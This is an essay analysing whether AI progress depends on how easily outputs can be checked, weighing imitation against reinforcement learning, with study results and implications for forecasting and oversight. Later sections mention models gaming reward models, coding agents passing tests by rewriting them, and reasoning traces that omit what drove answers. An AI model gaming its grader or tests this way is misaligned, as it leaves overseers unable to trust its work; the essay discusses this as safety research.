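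The findings on predictability seem to conflict with those of Clark and colleagues, who found that later training made word combinations rarer. But Clark and colleagues counted how often short sequences of words occur in a collection of human text, while Nik Khah and Bahreini measured predictability with a language model that could use the whole story so far. A phrase like "load-bearing" may be rare in human writing and still be easy to predict from its context. The studies also used different models, and the older OLMo-2 may have had too little reinforcement learning to show any side effects.

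### Evidence that would separate the explanations

The three explanations predict different patterns:

| Explanation | When prose should change | What should go wrong | What should help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neglect | Between generations, depending on what the company worked on | Prose improves more slowly than code | More effort on prose, without any loss in coding |
| Side effects of rewarding correct answers | During reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, and more with longer training | Prose becomes dense and hard to follow | Removing length penalties or rewarding clarity as well |
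| Narrowing | During supervised fine-tuning or preference training | Different answers sound alike, and unusual choices disappear | More varied examples, or training on the tastes of particular readers |

More than one of these explanations may be true at once, so comparing finished models won't be enough to show which ones apply. Opus 5.5's improvement, for example, fits the first two equally well, because nobody outside Anthropic knows what the company changed.

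A better test would start with several copies of one preference-trained model. One copy would get reinforcement learning on code and math, a second would get the same training with a length penalty, and a third would get it with a reward for clear prose instead. Readers who didn't know which copy was which would judge the writing and answer questions about what they had read. If comprehension fell only for the copy with the length penalty, the cause would be the penalty rather than the reward for correct answers. If the third copy wrote better than the first and was just as good at code, neglect of prose in training would be enough to explain much of the problem. To test whether writing becomes less varied, the same readers could compare many responses to one request from the base model and from each later stage, judging both variety and quality.

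Researchers could run this comparison now with an open model family such as Olmo, whose developers release models from several stages of training. The results might not carry over to the largest commercial models, which have had far more reinforcement learning, so the companies that make them would have to repeat it on their own unreleased checkpoints.

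## Does the claim hold only for reinforcement learning beyond human examples?

GPT-3 wrote short news articles that readers couldn't tell from real ones, and nobody had trained it against a grader. Whether this refutes the verifiability thesis depends on which kinds of training the thesis covers. People could mean at least four things by it:

| Version | Claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
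| Broad thesis | Ease of checking governs all training, including imitation | Models learn hard-to-verify skills early from human text, while easily checked skills lag |
| Restricted thesis | Ease of checking governs only what reinforcement learning adds to imitation | Reinforcement learning improves hard-to-verify skills as much, and for as long, as easily checked ones |
| Beyond-human thesis | Ease of checking governs only progress past the best human examples | A model surpasses the best people at a hard-to-verify skill without a reliable grader |
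| Imitation as checking | Predicting the next token is itself an easily checked task, so imitation was never an exception | Models fail to learn skills that people have recorded in large amounts of text |

### The broad thesis

For imitation, the amount of text seems to matter more than the ease of checking, as it did for PaLM's translations. Lin and colleagues found that their prompted base models lagged behind OpenAI's models mainly on code, math and science, where answers are easier to check. That is closer to the reverse of what we would expect if ease of checking governed imitation.

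Some hard-to-verify skills did not come early. GPT-3, for example, rarely gave advice as helpful as a person's. A defender could also say that Wei describes a tendency, but would then have to treat prose, summaries and the imitation of an author's style as exceptions, and the broad thesis does not explain why these skills in particular would be exceptions.

### Next-token prediction as an easily checked task

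A better defense is that imitation is a form of verification. Kim points out in *Rethinking Verifiability* that a competition math problem is hardly verifiable without its answer, because checking a solution from scratch is almost as hard as finding one. Training works because the developer has an answer key, which Kim calls "privileged information" since the model won't have it when it tries to solve a new problem. Wei also accepts answer keys as a way to make a task verifiable. Human text also provides an answer key, because a program can hide the next word, have the model guess it, and check the guess.

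Suppose an advice column contains the sentence "Before you help your brother, decide how much you can afford to lose," and the model has to predict "lose". Everyone can agree that "lose" came next. The model's penalty depends on the probability it gave "lose", and a computer can calculate it in a fraction of a second, for thousands of tokens at once. The same model always gets the same penalty for the same text, so the measurement has no noise. The penalty is also continuous, so raising the probability of "lose" from 0.3 to 0.4 reduces it.

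Next-token prediction therefore seems to meet all five of Wei's conditions. He acknowledges that most benchmarks meet only four, because an answer is either right or wrong. He credits progress on checkable tasks to many training steps, each with a lot of signal, and pretraining provides these too. By the earlier estimates, the six tokens of "The soup was too salty." carry as much information as about 2,000 pass-or-fail attempts at a task the model solves once in a thousand tries.

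Karpathy also gives this argument some support. He writes that developers can optimize a verifiable task "directly or via reinforcement learning". One of his example objectives is classification accuracy, which developers usually improve by training on labeled examples.

However, Wei asks for a check that closely tracks the quality of the solution, and the next-token loss tracks only the accuracy of the guess, which makes it a very noisy check on writing. The columnist wrote "lose", but "spare" might be just as good, and the column as a whole might be bad advice. In the LIMA experiment, the loss on unseen answers got worse while the model's responses got better.

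Counting imitation as verification also makes the thesis too broad. A program can check next-word predictions as easily in a eulogy or a horoscope as in a proof, so the main remaining difference between written skills is how much text of each kind people have produced. The thesis would then predict that models learn to write good eulogies if enough eulogies exist, whether or not anyone can grade one. This may be roughly right, although advice fits poorly, because people have published a great deal of it and GPT-3 still gave it badly. But the prediction doesn't depend on Wei's five conditions, and the broader thesis no longer explains why AI is much better at verifiable tasks than at others, which is the pattern he wanted to explain.

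It is more informative to separate imitation from reinforcement learning, as Byrnes (2026) does in *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL*. He expects imitation to make models competent where there is human text to learn from, and reinforcement learning to do so where a program can check the results. Models seem to do best where they have both, as in debugging software.

### Rewarding a model for making a recorded answer likely

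Some recent methods fall between imitation and checking. They use reinforcement learning, but the reward is the probability that the model gives to an answer somebody has already written down. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, call their version VeriFree. They wanted to train models to reason about subjects such as law and chemistry, where a program often can't tell whether a differently worded answer is correct. Their method works as follows:

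1. The model reads a question, x, and writes out its reasoning, z.
2. When it is about to answer, a program inserts the reference answer, y*, instead.
3. The reward is the probability the model gives to that answer, R = p(y* | x, z).
4. Training makes highly rewarded reasoning more likely. It also trains the model to produce y* after that reasoning, with a weight of R.

Suppose the model gives the reference answer a probability of 0.3. If it answered freely, it would produce that answer 30% of the time, so a program that awarded 1 for an exact match and 0 for anything else would award 0.3 on average. VeriFree awards 0.3 every time, which makes the training signal steadier. Both rewards are equivalent to a true test of correctness only if the answer has a single correct wording. If the reference is "8/5", a model that was going to write "1.6" gets a low reward for a correct answer.

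The second part of step 4 is imitation, but the weight makes it selective. If the model's reasoning ends with seven apples and the correct answer is six, the model will probably assign "six" a low probability, so it learns little from the example. That is better than learning to write "six" after reasoning that leads to seven.

Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3 base models on about 61,000 questions, all with answers of fewer than seven tokens. The eight-billion-parameter version improved from 59.8% to 67.2% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of many academic subjects. A similar model trained with a separate AI checking its answers reached 65.9%. So the probability of a recorded answer can replace a verifier, at least when the answers are short.

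Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, also tested longer answers. They compared VeriFree's reward with its logarithm, log p(y* | x, z), which is the total next-token loss on the answer with the sign reversed. For example, if a reference answer has 200 tokens and the model gives each one a probability of 0.3, the probability of the whole answer is about 10⁻¹⁰⁵. If better reasoning raised the probability of each token to 0.31, VeriFree's reward would still be practically zero, but the logarithm would rise from −241 to −234, a difference the model can learn from.

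The researchers trained two small models, a Llama model and a Qwen model, each with about three billion parameters. On math problems, they measured the share of correct answers. They had no such measure for long answers, so they reported perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token. Lower is better, and a perplexity of 3 means the model is about as uncertain as when choosing among three equally likely tokens.

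| Test | Before training | Reward for correct answers | Probability reward | Log-probability reward | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short math answers, Llama (% correct) | 17.1 | 42.7 | 44.2 | 43.3 | 14.4 |
| Short math answers, Qwen (% correct) | 21.2 | 55.9 | 56.5 | 56.8 | 18.3 |
| Long proofs, Llama (perplexity) | 3.62 | Not used | 3.62 | 3.04 | 3.04 |
| Long proofs, Qwen (perplexity) | 3.27 | Not used | 3.27 | 2.77 | 2.77 |
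| General requests, Llama (perplexity) | 3.85 | Not used | 4.84 | 2.56 | 2.56 |
| General requests, Qwen (perplexity) | 4.04 | Not used | 3.66 | 2.44 | 2.44 |

For short answers, both likelihood rewards worked about as well as checking, and far better than fine-tuning the model to answer without reasoning. For long answers, the probability reward mostly failed, and the log-probability reward only matched fine-tuning. This was because the models stopped reasoning, which turned the method into ordinary imitation. Llama's reasoning before a proof fell from an average of 474 tokens before training to nine afterward, and some of those nine were only formatting.

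Kwiatkowski and colleagues tried penalizing short reasoning, which kept the reasoning long but made the results worse. They also note that another team trained for about ten times as long with a related reward and eventually did better than fine-tuning on long answers, so the limit may be partly due to too little computation. Perplexity measures only how likely the reference answer became, so we can't tell from this study which method produced the best answers.

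Even so, the results are a reason not to treat imitation as just another kind of check. Reinforcement learning added a lot on short math answers, where matching the reference was a good test, but nothing on long answers, where matching was a poor test because people could write a good answer in many ways.

It may help to check only the parts of a reference that a good answer should share with it. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, had a language model pick out keywords, amounting to about 15% of each reference, and write small programs to test features such as length and formatting. They then rewarded a Qwen model with three billion parameters for including the keywords in the right order and passing the style tests. These are its average scores on five tests of open-ended requests:

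| Training | Examples | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 9.6 |
| Reinforcement learning, BLEU as the reward | 10,000 | 23.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 10,000 | 26.7 |
| Reinforcement learning, likelihood of the reference as the reward | 10,000 | 27.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, reward model | 10,000 | 28.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 100,000 | 30.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, keywords and style tests as the reward | 10,000 | 31.1 |

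Training against BLEU was worse than imitating the same number of examples, so using a bad enough grader can be worse than using none. The keyword method did best, but it was only slightly better than imitating ten times as many examples. One of the five tests also checks whether the model follows instructions about things like length and format, which the style programs may have rewarded directly. GPT-4o-mini wrote the references, so the study is about learning from another model's answers rather than from human text.

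### Summaries that beat the human references

If the claim covers only reinforcement learning beyond human examples, GPT-3's prose does not contradict it, because GPT-3 learned to write by imitation. Preference training is harder to reconcile with the claim, because it made Stiennon and colleagues' summaries better than the human-written references, even though the grader was noisy.

This result is compatible with the restricted thesis if verifiability is a matter of degree. A reward model for summaries is fast, scalable and continuous, as Wei's conditions require, but it is noisy. We should therefore expect reinforcement learning to help for a while, and for longer with a better grader. Stiennon and colleagues found this when they compared their reward models with ROUGE. Motwani and colleagues found much the same in fiction, where changing the judge's criteria kept the stories improving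 for longer. In a 2024 post, Karpathy described this as a general limit of RLHF, saying that developers can't run it "for too long" before the model learns to game the reward model.

Several groups are trying to build graders that stay reliable for longer. *Writing-Zero* (2025) trains a judge that compares pairs of texts using principles of good writing, and reports stable reinforcement learning on creative work. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) trains a reward to recognize expert writing. When the only reward was a language model's rubric scores, features such as sentence length and semicolon use drifted away from human habits. Adding simple programs that measured these features brought them back toward human levels without lowering the rubric scores, which evidently did not reflect the drift. Such programs can correct only features that they can measure.

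If verifiability is treated as a matter of degree, a defender of the claim can say that any skill reinforcement learning improves must have been easier to verify than it looked. To rule this out, researchers would have to measure the graders' accuracy before training, for example by how often each agrees with experts. They could then give several tasks the same amount of reinforcement learning and see whether performance improved more, and for longer, on the tasks with better graders. The comparison of ROUGE with reward models is a small test of this kind, but it covers only one task.

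### Progress past the best human examples

The beyond-human thesis would be false if "human examples" meant whatever demonstrations a model trained on. The summarization models surpassed their demonstrations using a noisy grader, and some of the chess models did so without a grader. But hurried Reddit summaries and games by weak players are far from the best that people can do. The best news summarizer only matched paid freelance writers, and in 2026 Liu and colleagues' annotators still preferred human summaries overall.

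AI has clearly surpassed the best people in some areas where results can be checked well. AlphaZero surpassed centuries of human knowledge of chess and Go in training runs that Byrnes puts at 72 hours. It learned by playing against itself, and the rules determined who had won. Wei's main example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes many solutions to a problem and keeps the ones that score best. It can work on problems such as finding the smallest hexagon that holds 11 hexagons with sides of length 1. Language models have also solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve.

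These cases show that a good check can take AI past the best people, but they don't show that a good check is necessary or that it is enough by itself. Byrnes thinks it is unclear whether language models could master a checkable subject very far from anything people have thought about. AlphaZero learned without human examples, but in games with simple, complete rules. Mathematics is less clear, because models had learned a lot of it from human text before they proved anything new.

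It is harder to find out whether a model can surpass the best people at a skill that has no good check. Someone would have to recognize that a model's novels were better than any person's, and if they could do this reliably, the skill would have a good check after all. So if we haven't seen such novels, it might be because models can't write them or because we can't recognize them. But if readers 50 years from now valued a model's novels above the best human ones, that would be strong evidence against the thesis, because their judgment would have come too late to train the model.

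### Does practice on checkable tasks improve other skills?

Training on one task can also improve another. If practice on math problems makes a model better at conversation, it matters less whether conversation is easy to check. Karpathy's 2025 statement allows for this, but he describes relying on it as "fingers crossed".

In the study by Bhaskar and colleagues, the math-trained models that did poorly at chat and creative writing came from other teams. Some of them had learned by imitating a stronger model's solutions rather than by reinforcement learning.

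In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) found that this difference matters. They trained copies of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same math problems. One copy imitated a larger model's written reasoning, and another got reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers. Both improved greatly at math. On four other tests that need little reasoning, the original model averaged 45.7. The average rose to 53.2 after reinforcement learning but fell to 21.1 after imitation.

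Huan and colleagues also divided the average relative gain on these tests by the average relative gain in math. The result was 29% for reinforcement learning and −41% for imitation. But nearly nine-tenths of reinforcement learning's relative gain on these tests came from one test of answering questions in a conversation, where the score rose from 10.0 to 28.2. A program can score all four tests, so the results show that math practice can improve other checkable tasks, but they are little evidence about prose or advice.

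Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, studied open-ended requests. They trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen base model several times with the same amount of reinforcement learning, varying only the requests and the reward. Some runs based the reward on checking final answers, while others used a reward model that was trained on human preferences and never given a correct answer. Another language model judged the chat tests.

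| Requests | Reward | Math (MATH500) | Code (HumanEval) | Chat (AlpacaEval 2) | Chat (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Math problems | Answer check | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Math problems | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Questions in many subjects | Answer check | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Questions in many subjects | Reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
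| Everyday requests | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on math with an answer check raised a model's chat score on AlpacaEval 2 from 4.3 to 29.9, but training on everyday requests raised it about twice as much. Another team's model, trained with an answer check on 46 times as many questions, scored only 30.3. Some of the gain from math training may also have been superficial, since a few examples in the prompt can greatly improve a base model's responses without any training.

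These results fit the restricted thesis fairly well on chat, where reinforcement learning worked best when the grader could judge the whole response, but badly on math. Training on everyday requests without an answer key raised the math score almost as much as training on math problems with one. If ease of checking determined what reinforcement learning adds, the answer key should have given the math runs a large advantage.

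Yin and colleagues suggest that the reward model may have learned to recognize good reasoning from people's preferences. Alternatively, short training may mostly make a model more reliable at math it already knows, and many kinds of practice may be enough for that. Jiang and colleagues gave a small Qwen model random rewards, and its score on the MATH benchmark still rose from 54.0 to 59.7, close to the 60.6 it reached with their own method. Its average score on open-ended requests rose only from 9.6 to 11.0. The random rewards didn't help a larger model at math, so the effect may be peculiar to the small one. Still, the result is a reason not to infer much from early math gains about which reward produced them.

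Training with an answer key did work better on the hardest problems. On recent competition exams, the model trained on math with an answer check scored 14.3%, compared with 11.7% for the one trained on everyday requests. The difference is small, but the restricted thesis would predict one here, because the base model could seldom solve these problems and had more to gain from an accurate check. Each run took only about three hours on eight processors, so the study doesn't show what would happen with as much reinforcement learning as companies use.

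### Was the restriction there from the start?

The restriction to reinforcement learning is older than the best-known statements of the thesis. It would be suspicious if defenders had added it only after somebody pointed out that GPT-3 could write. In his 2024 post, Karpathy was already discussing reinforcement learning specifically when he asked, "how do you give an objective reward for summarizing an article?" His 2025 statement mentions imitation as a separate route to skills that nobody can verify. Wei's law is worded more broadly, but his argument for it was about reinforcement learning from the start.

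So neither of them is inventing an excuse. However, Karpathy called imitation one of the "weaker means", which seems wrong as a description of how models reached their current ability to write prose. It may be right about how far imitation can take them, since he was contrasting it with training that might take models past top experts. People who took the thesis to mean that AI would learn to write and summarize last do need to revise their view.

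The restriction is also plausible because reinforcement learning learns from scores, so its results should depend on how good the scores are, while imitation doesn't need them. If so, models should have little advantage on checkable tasks before reinforcement learning and gain one as it goes on, which the broad thesis doesn't predict. The prompted base models fit the first part of this prediction. Tülu 3 fits the second, since RLVR raised its math score much more than its chat score. The study by Yin and colleagues is the main evidence against the restriction.

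The restricted thesis holds up best, if we read it as a claim about how far training can go. Reinforcement learning can improve a skill even with a poor grader, but with a more reliable grader, training can continue longer before the model starts to exploit the grader's mistakes. The beyond-human thesis may also be true, but it is much harder to test.

Current models' success at code supports the restricted thesis less than it seems to, because companies have also put more effort into code than into prose. A fairer test would train both skills with the same amount of reinforcement learning, using the best available grader for each, until expert judges saw no further improvement in either.

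## What the restricted claim implies for forecasts and for oversight

If the restricted claim is right, a forecaster needs to know how many human examples of a task exist, as well as whether a program can check the results. Byrnes suggests considering both, and the table does so for four tasks.

| | A program can check the results | No program can check the results |
|---|---|---|
| Many human examples | Debugging software: arrives early, then passes the best people | Personal advice: sounds plausible early, then improves slowly beyond good human advice |
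| Few human examples | Proving theorems by methods unlike any in print: arrives late, but may then go far past people | Supervising an AI more capable than any person: arrives last, and people may not recognize it when it does |

Human examples mainly affect when a model acquires a skill, because reinforcement learning has nothing to reward until the model sometimes succeeds. Checking each step separately can reduce the number of attempts needed. Byrnes gives the example of a 20-step solution where the model gets each step right 10% of the time. The model would need about 10²⁰ attempts to get the whole solution right, but only about 200 if a program confirmed each step before the model went on to the next. The reduction is smaller in mathematics, because a program can confirm that a step is valid but not that it leads toward the theorem.

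The checks mainly affect how good the model eventually gets. Suppose it writes 100 drafts and a grader picks the best. If quality and scores both follow bell curves, the chosen draft will on average be better than a typical one by

2.5 × ρ × σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the drafts' quality and ρ is the correlation between score and quality. A perfect check gains 2.5 standard deviations. A judge with a correlation of 0.41, like the one in *Frankentext* for plot and creativity, gains about one. Training on the chosen drafts and repeating the process adds more, but ρ tends to fall as the model learns what the grader overlooks.

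The two theses therefore differ most about advice. The broad thesis predicts that models will learn to give advice long after they learn to debug. The restricted thesis predicts that they will become passable at both at about the same time and then improve faster at debugging.

### Checks without examples

When Byrnes wrote in July 2026, he knew of no case where a check had been enough for AI to master a subject very far from anything people had thought about. AI has since produced a series of mathematical proofs that bear on whether a check can be enough. Mathematics has an unusually good check in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer confirm every step of a proof.

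OpenAI began training a new internal model on August 28, 2026. By September 21 the model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem about how fluids behave, which carries a million-dollar prize, and more than 100 other open problems, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. On October 6 the company published 372 results. It said most came from a single prompt to a single agent, as Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*.

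One result was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which is roughly the claim that satisfying many constraints at once can be extremely hard even if a poor approximation will do. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) quotes his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked toward a proof for years. She says the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test", where a code is a way of writing information with built-in redundancy. She adds that it is neither of two codes already known in the field, and calls it the work of aliens.

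This is fairly direct evidence that AI can invent the central device of a proof. But mathematicians were close to a related result. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that Dor Minzer of MIT heard rumors of OpenAI's proof on September 11. Three days later, he and two doctoral students posted 95 pages proving a weaker conjecture. They also used a new code of their own, according to *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu. So experts already thought a new code was worth looking for, even if they would not have found this one.

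Other proofs seem closer to existing mathematics. In late October, OpenAI disproved the exponential time hypothesis, which says that solving a standard kind of logic puzzle with n yes-or-no variables takes at least 2^(cn) steps, for some constant c above zero. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that two computer scientists soon posted simpler proofs. A month after the announcement there was an even simpler one, as Cook (2026) notes in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. People who can rework a proof this quickly must already have most of the concepts it uses.

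In November, Anthropic and OpenAI both proved that VP and VNP, two classes of algebraic problems, are different, which settled a conjecture from 1979 (Quanta Magazine, *Transformation*). In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) thought, from what he had understood so far, that the two proofs used similar techniques. Both contain an elaborate compression step and end with diagonalization, which he calls "the oldest trick in the book". The similarity may mean that the companies' models drew on the same literature, or only that few approaches to this problem work.

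Expert opinion in mathematics has sometimes been wrong. Multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers takes about n^ω steps, and for decades colleagues told Aaronson they were extremely confident that ω was 2. Aaronson (2026) reports in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that OpenAI proved it is exactly 9/4. Quanta Magazine reports that AI also found a mathematical object that an influential 1996 paper had ruled out. A model that repeated the most common opinion would have been wrong both times, like the translators who think "actuellement" means "actually". A model can correct a common mistake by producing a proof that passes a check, which it can't do by imitation alone.

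It is too early to say how much the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, owes to known ideas. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with Claude and released it on November 20 as 17.4 million lines of Lean code (Aaronson 2026, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*). Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", and the mathematician Kevin Buzzard said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (McBurnett 2026, *After the heroes*). The proof's length doesn't show that its ideas are new, since Alpöge later said that he had made it long as a joke and that most of it was probably unnecessary (Landymore 2026, *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

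People posed all these famous problems and wrote much of the mathematics the models had learned. The Algorithmic Bridge reports that in August, Noam Brown of OpenAI said the company's model was not building new branches of mathematics or posing interesting conjectures. The proofs fall between the two cells on the left of the table, because people had written many proofs, but not these. They show that AI can outperform the best experts on checkable problems those experts had worked on for decades, but not that it can do so in a subject people have never thought about. Researchers could test that with an invented formal system that has its own axioms, a proof checker and no literature.

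Lean can check whether a proof is correct, but not whether it is clearly written. The proof in the Unique Games paper has a Lean certificate, but Moshkovitz found the paper so badly written that she thought nobody could read it without AI help. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI promised better citations and exposition in future releases. The contrast between the proof's correctness and the paper's clarity fits the restricted thesis, although the model had presumably read plenty of clearer papers, so imitation should have taught it to write better. Training that rewarded only correct answers may have made the writing worse.

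### Measuring skills that have no grader

A model that learns by imitation may have a skill before anyone can measure it, which is a problem for oversight if the skill could do harm. For example, people have published a great deal of persuasive writing, but no program can reliably tell whether a text will change somebody's mind. A developer who believed the broad thesis would expect models to become persuasive late and might put off testing for it, whereas the restricted thesis is a reason to test early.

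Tests can also easily miss a skill. PaLM's translations improved greatly when the prompt used a language's own name, so a single badly worded prompt can make a model look incapable. A model may also display a skill only occasionally. If it does so in 1% of responses, there is an 82% chance that the skill will never appear in a test with 20 requests. Developers therefore need to try several prompts with many samples each, and to have experts judge the results. If they test the base model as well as the finished one, they can also learn which skills came from pretraining.

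Forecasters have a similar problem because popular benchmarks mostly cover checkable tasks. Someone who extrapolates from benchmark scores is mainly forecasting performance on the tasks in the left-hand column of the table.

### Getting past experts without an automatic check

A company that wants a model to outperform experts at a task with no automatic check needs better demonstrations, transfer from other tasks, or a better grader. Practice on math has so far improved chat less than direct training with a reward model, and graders for prose become unreliable under heavy use. Companies therefore have a reason to buy demonstrations from experts.

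Companies don't publish how much they spend on this. Byrnes cites an estimate of $10 billion to $15 billion a year per company for "data", but the figure also includes reinforcement learning environments, and he couldn't separate the two. One reader of his essay guesses that AI companies have paid at least 100,000 people with roughly graduate-level skills to give training feedback, directly or through contractors. Based on these rough figures, companies still seem to consider human expertise worth paying for.

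Even a large budget buys little text compared with the amount used in pretraining. If a company spent $1 billion on experts who charged $100 and wrote 500 usable words an hour, it would get five billion words, or about seven billion tokens. That is less than 1% of PaLM's training data. Paid demonstrations are better for improving particular skills, as LIMA's 1,000 examples did, than for replacing web text.

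Experts can also help a model produce the demonstrations. The same reader describes a method in which a person gives the model hints until it solves a problem, and the company then trains the model on the transcript with the hints removed. The resulting example may be better than either would have written alone. But on a task without a check, the person has to judge whether the model succeeded, so the person's errors also go into the training data.

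Another reader points out that if models get most of their ability from human work, then once companies have used the existing stock, their progress could depend on how fast people produce more, not on computing power. Under the restricted claim, this limit applies mainly to tasks whose results can't be checked. New text is also less useful than it looks, because models write a growing share of it.

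### Errors that look right

A model that imitates people can make mistakes that read like correct work, which makes them harder to catch.

Suppose a reviewer checks 100 technical arguments, of which 60 are right, and accepts 57 of the right ones. If the wrong ones look crude and the reviewer catches 80% of them, 8 get through, and 88% of the accepted arguments are right. If the wrong ones look as professional as the rest and the reviewer catches only 20%, 32 get through, and only 64% of the accepted arguments are right. The author is equally accurate in both cases, but in the second, the reviewer's approval is much weaker evidence that an argument is right.

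Something similar happened in mathematics, even with very capable models. Only some of OpenAI's October results came with Lean certificates. The day after the release, the company withdrew three papers because of a sign error and corrected 14 others, according to Huxiu. By November 20, Aaronson knew of several retractions among AI results without a certificate and none among those with one. The certified results may have differed in other ways too, but this is what we would expect if how an argument looks is a poor guide to whether it is correct. Advice and policy analysis have no proof checker equivalent to Lean.

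### Hard-to-verify safety research

Some AI safety research is easy to check. A researcher looking for requests that make a model misbehave can count how many work. But it may take years to find out whether a training method that is safe now will remain safe for much more capable models, and until then researchers have to rely on arguments.

On questions like this, models will probably work at roughly the level of human experts, because they learn by imitating experts' papers and discussions. Choosing likely continuations helps them avoid some of the experts' occasional mistakes, but there is no accurate score to train them much beyond that level. They could be worse at safety research than at older subjects, because its literature is much smaller. Expert-level work would still be valuable, since a company can run many copies of a model at once.

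Such models should also make human kinds of mistakes. This helps reviewers, who know that researchers sometimes overstate what a small experiment shows or neglect an inconvenient result. But the reviewers have read the same literature and may have the same blind spots. If ten reviewers each missed 30% of errors independently, all ten would miss a given error about six times in a million. If a fifth of errors are of a kind nobody in the field looks for, though, all ten will miss them. Adding AI reviewers that learned from the same papers wouldn't help with those errors.

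Training a model on reviewers' approval could make this worse, because reinforcement learning would favor errors the reviewers miss. It would be safer to break an argument into parts and use automatic checks wherever possible, while keeping some human reviewers whose judgments are never used in training.

The restricted thesis also implies that reinforcement learning should speed up capabilities research more than safety research that relies on argument, because capabilities research often has quick tests, such as benchmark scores.

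### Does imitation make models more human-like?

Byrnes thinks the two kinds of training also lead to different behavior. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earns a high score, so he expects a model that gets its abilities this way to pursue the score ruthlessly. He expects imitation to produce behavior within the human range, including human faults. His example is Sydney, the Bing chatbot of 2023, which he says had no reinforcement learning and behaved very badly, but in a human way.

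He concludes that current models are partly considerate because they learned mostly from people, and that further reinforcement learning will dilute this, though he doesn't know how fast. But if a relatively small amount of reinforcement learning has already caused obvious problems, he considers that a bad sign for models that get much more of it.

One reader objected that the amount of information a model gets from each training stage is a poor guide to its character, because its goals may make up very little of that information. Human text also includes sociopaths' notebooks and stories about deliberately strange aliens. Reinforcement learning could combine and exaggerate such material, so a model that started from human text might still end up unlike any normal person. Byrnes called this reader's overall view very reasonable.

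Another reader, who works with coding agents, observed that the agents could pass a test by rewriting it and occasionally do, but usually solve the problem as intended. The reader took this as a sign that reinforcement learning can produce agents that pursue goals without being ruthless. Byrnes replied that a model can also learn to pursue goals by imitation, since human text describes many people doing so.

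That is a fair reply, but it makes his theory hard to test on finished models, because he can attribute considerate behavior to imitation and ruthless behavior to reinforcement learning, whatever mixture of the two a model shows. A better test would give copies of one model different amounts of reinforcement learning and count how often each copy cheats when it has the chance. It should also vary how well the grader detects cheating, because a grader that rewards cheating would teach it directly.

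The argument also bears on whether people can supervise models by reading their reasoning. If most of a model's ability comes from human text, its reasoning should stay readable unless companies change how they train models. One reader replied that cost matters too, because pretraining is cheapest with designs that happen to make models reason in text. As reinforcement learning takes a larger share of the budget, companies have less reason to keep those designs. Even readable reasoning may omit what determined the answer, so reading it isn't sufficient for oversight.

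### Predictions that would separate the two theses

Researchers could test the following predictions by the end of 2027. The thresholds are judgments, but setting them in advance would make it harder to explain away a failed prediction.

Researchers could test the restricted thesis against the broad one using 100 written tasks and an open base model with searchable training text, such as one of the Olmo models. They would rate each task on Wei's five conditions and estimate how many demonstrations of it the training text contains. They would then give the model a few examples of each task and have experts compare its work with a competent person's. Among tasks with similar numbers of demonstrations, the restricted thesis predicts little relation between ease of checking and performance, with a correlation below 0.2. The broad thesis predicts a clear relation, with a correlation above, say,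 0.4.

**Stories and code.** Researchers could train some copies of one base model on 10,000 professional demonstrations, either of short stories or of programming tasks. They could train other copies on the same two tasks by reinforcement learning, with equal computation and the best grader available for each. Experts would then compare each copy's work with a professional's, without knowing which is which, and the score would be how often they prefer the model's. If the restricted thesis is right, imitation should raise this score by similar amounts for stories and code, within ten percentage points, while reinforcement learning should raise it at least 20 points more for code. If the broad thesis is right, both methods should produce a gap of at least 20 points in favor of code.

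Researchers could test the restricted claim with 200 unsolved mathematical problems that can be stated in Lean, half from fields with a large literature and half from fields with a small one. Lean can check proofs equally well in both halves. One model would attempt all the problems, with the same amount of computation for each. If human examples matter as much as the restricted claim implies, the model should solve at least twice as many problems in the fields with a large literature. If ease of checking matters instead, it should solve about as many in each half. The problems should be ones that few people have attempted, because the famous open problems in a well-studied field may be those that many people have already tried and failed to solve.
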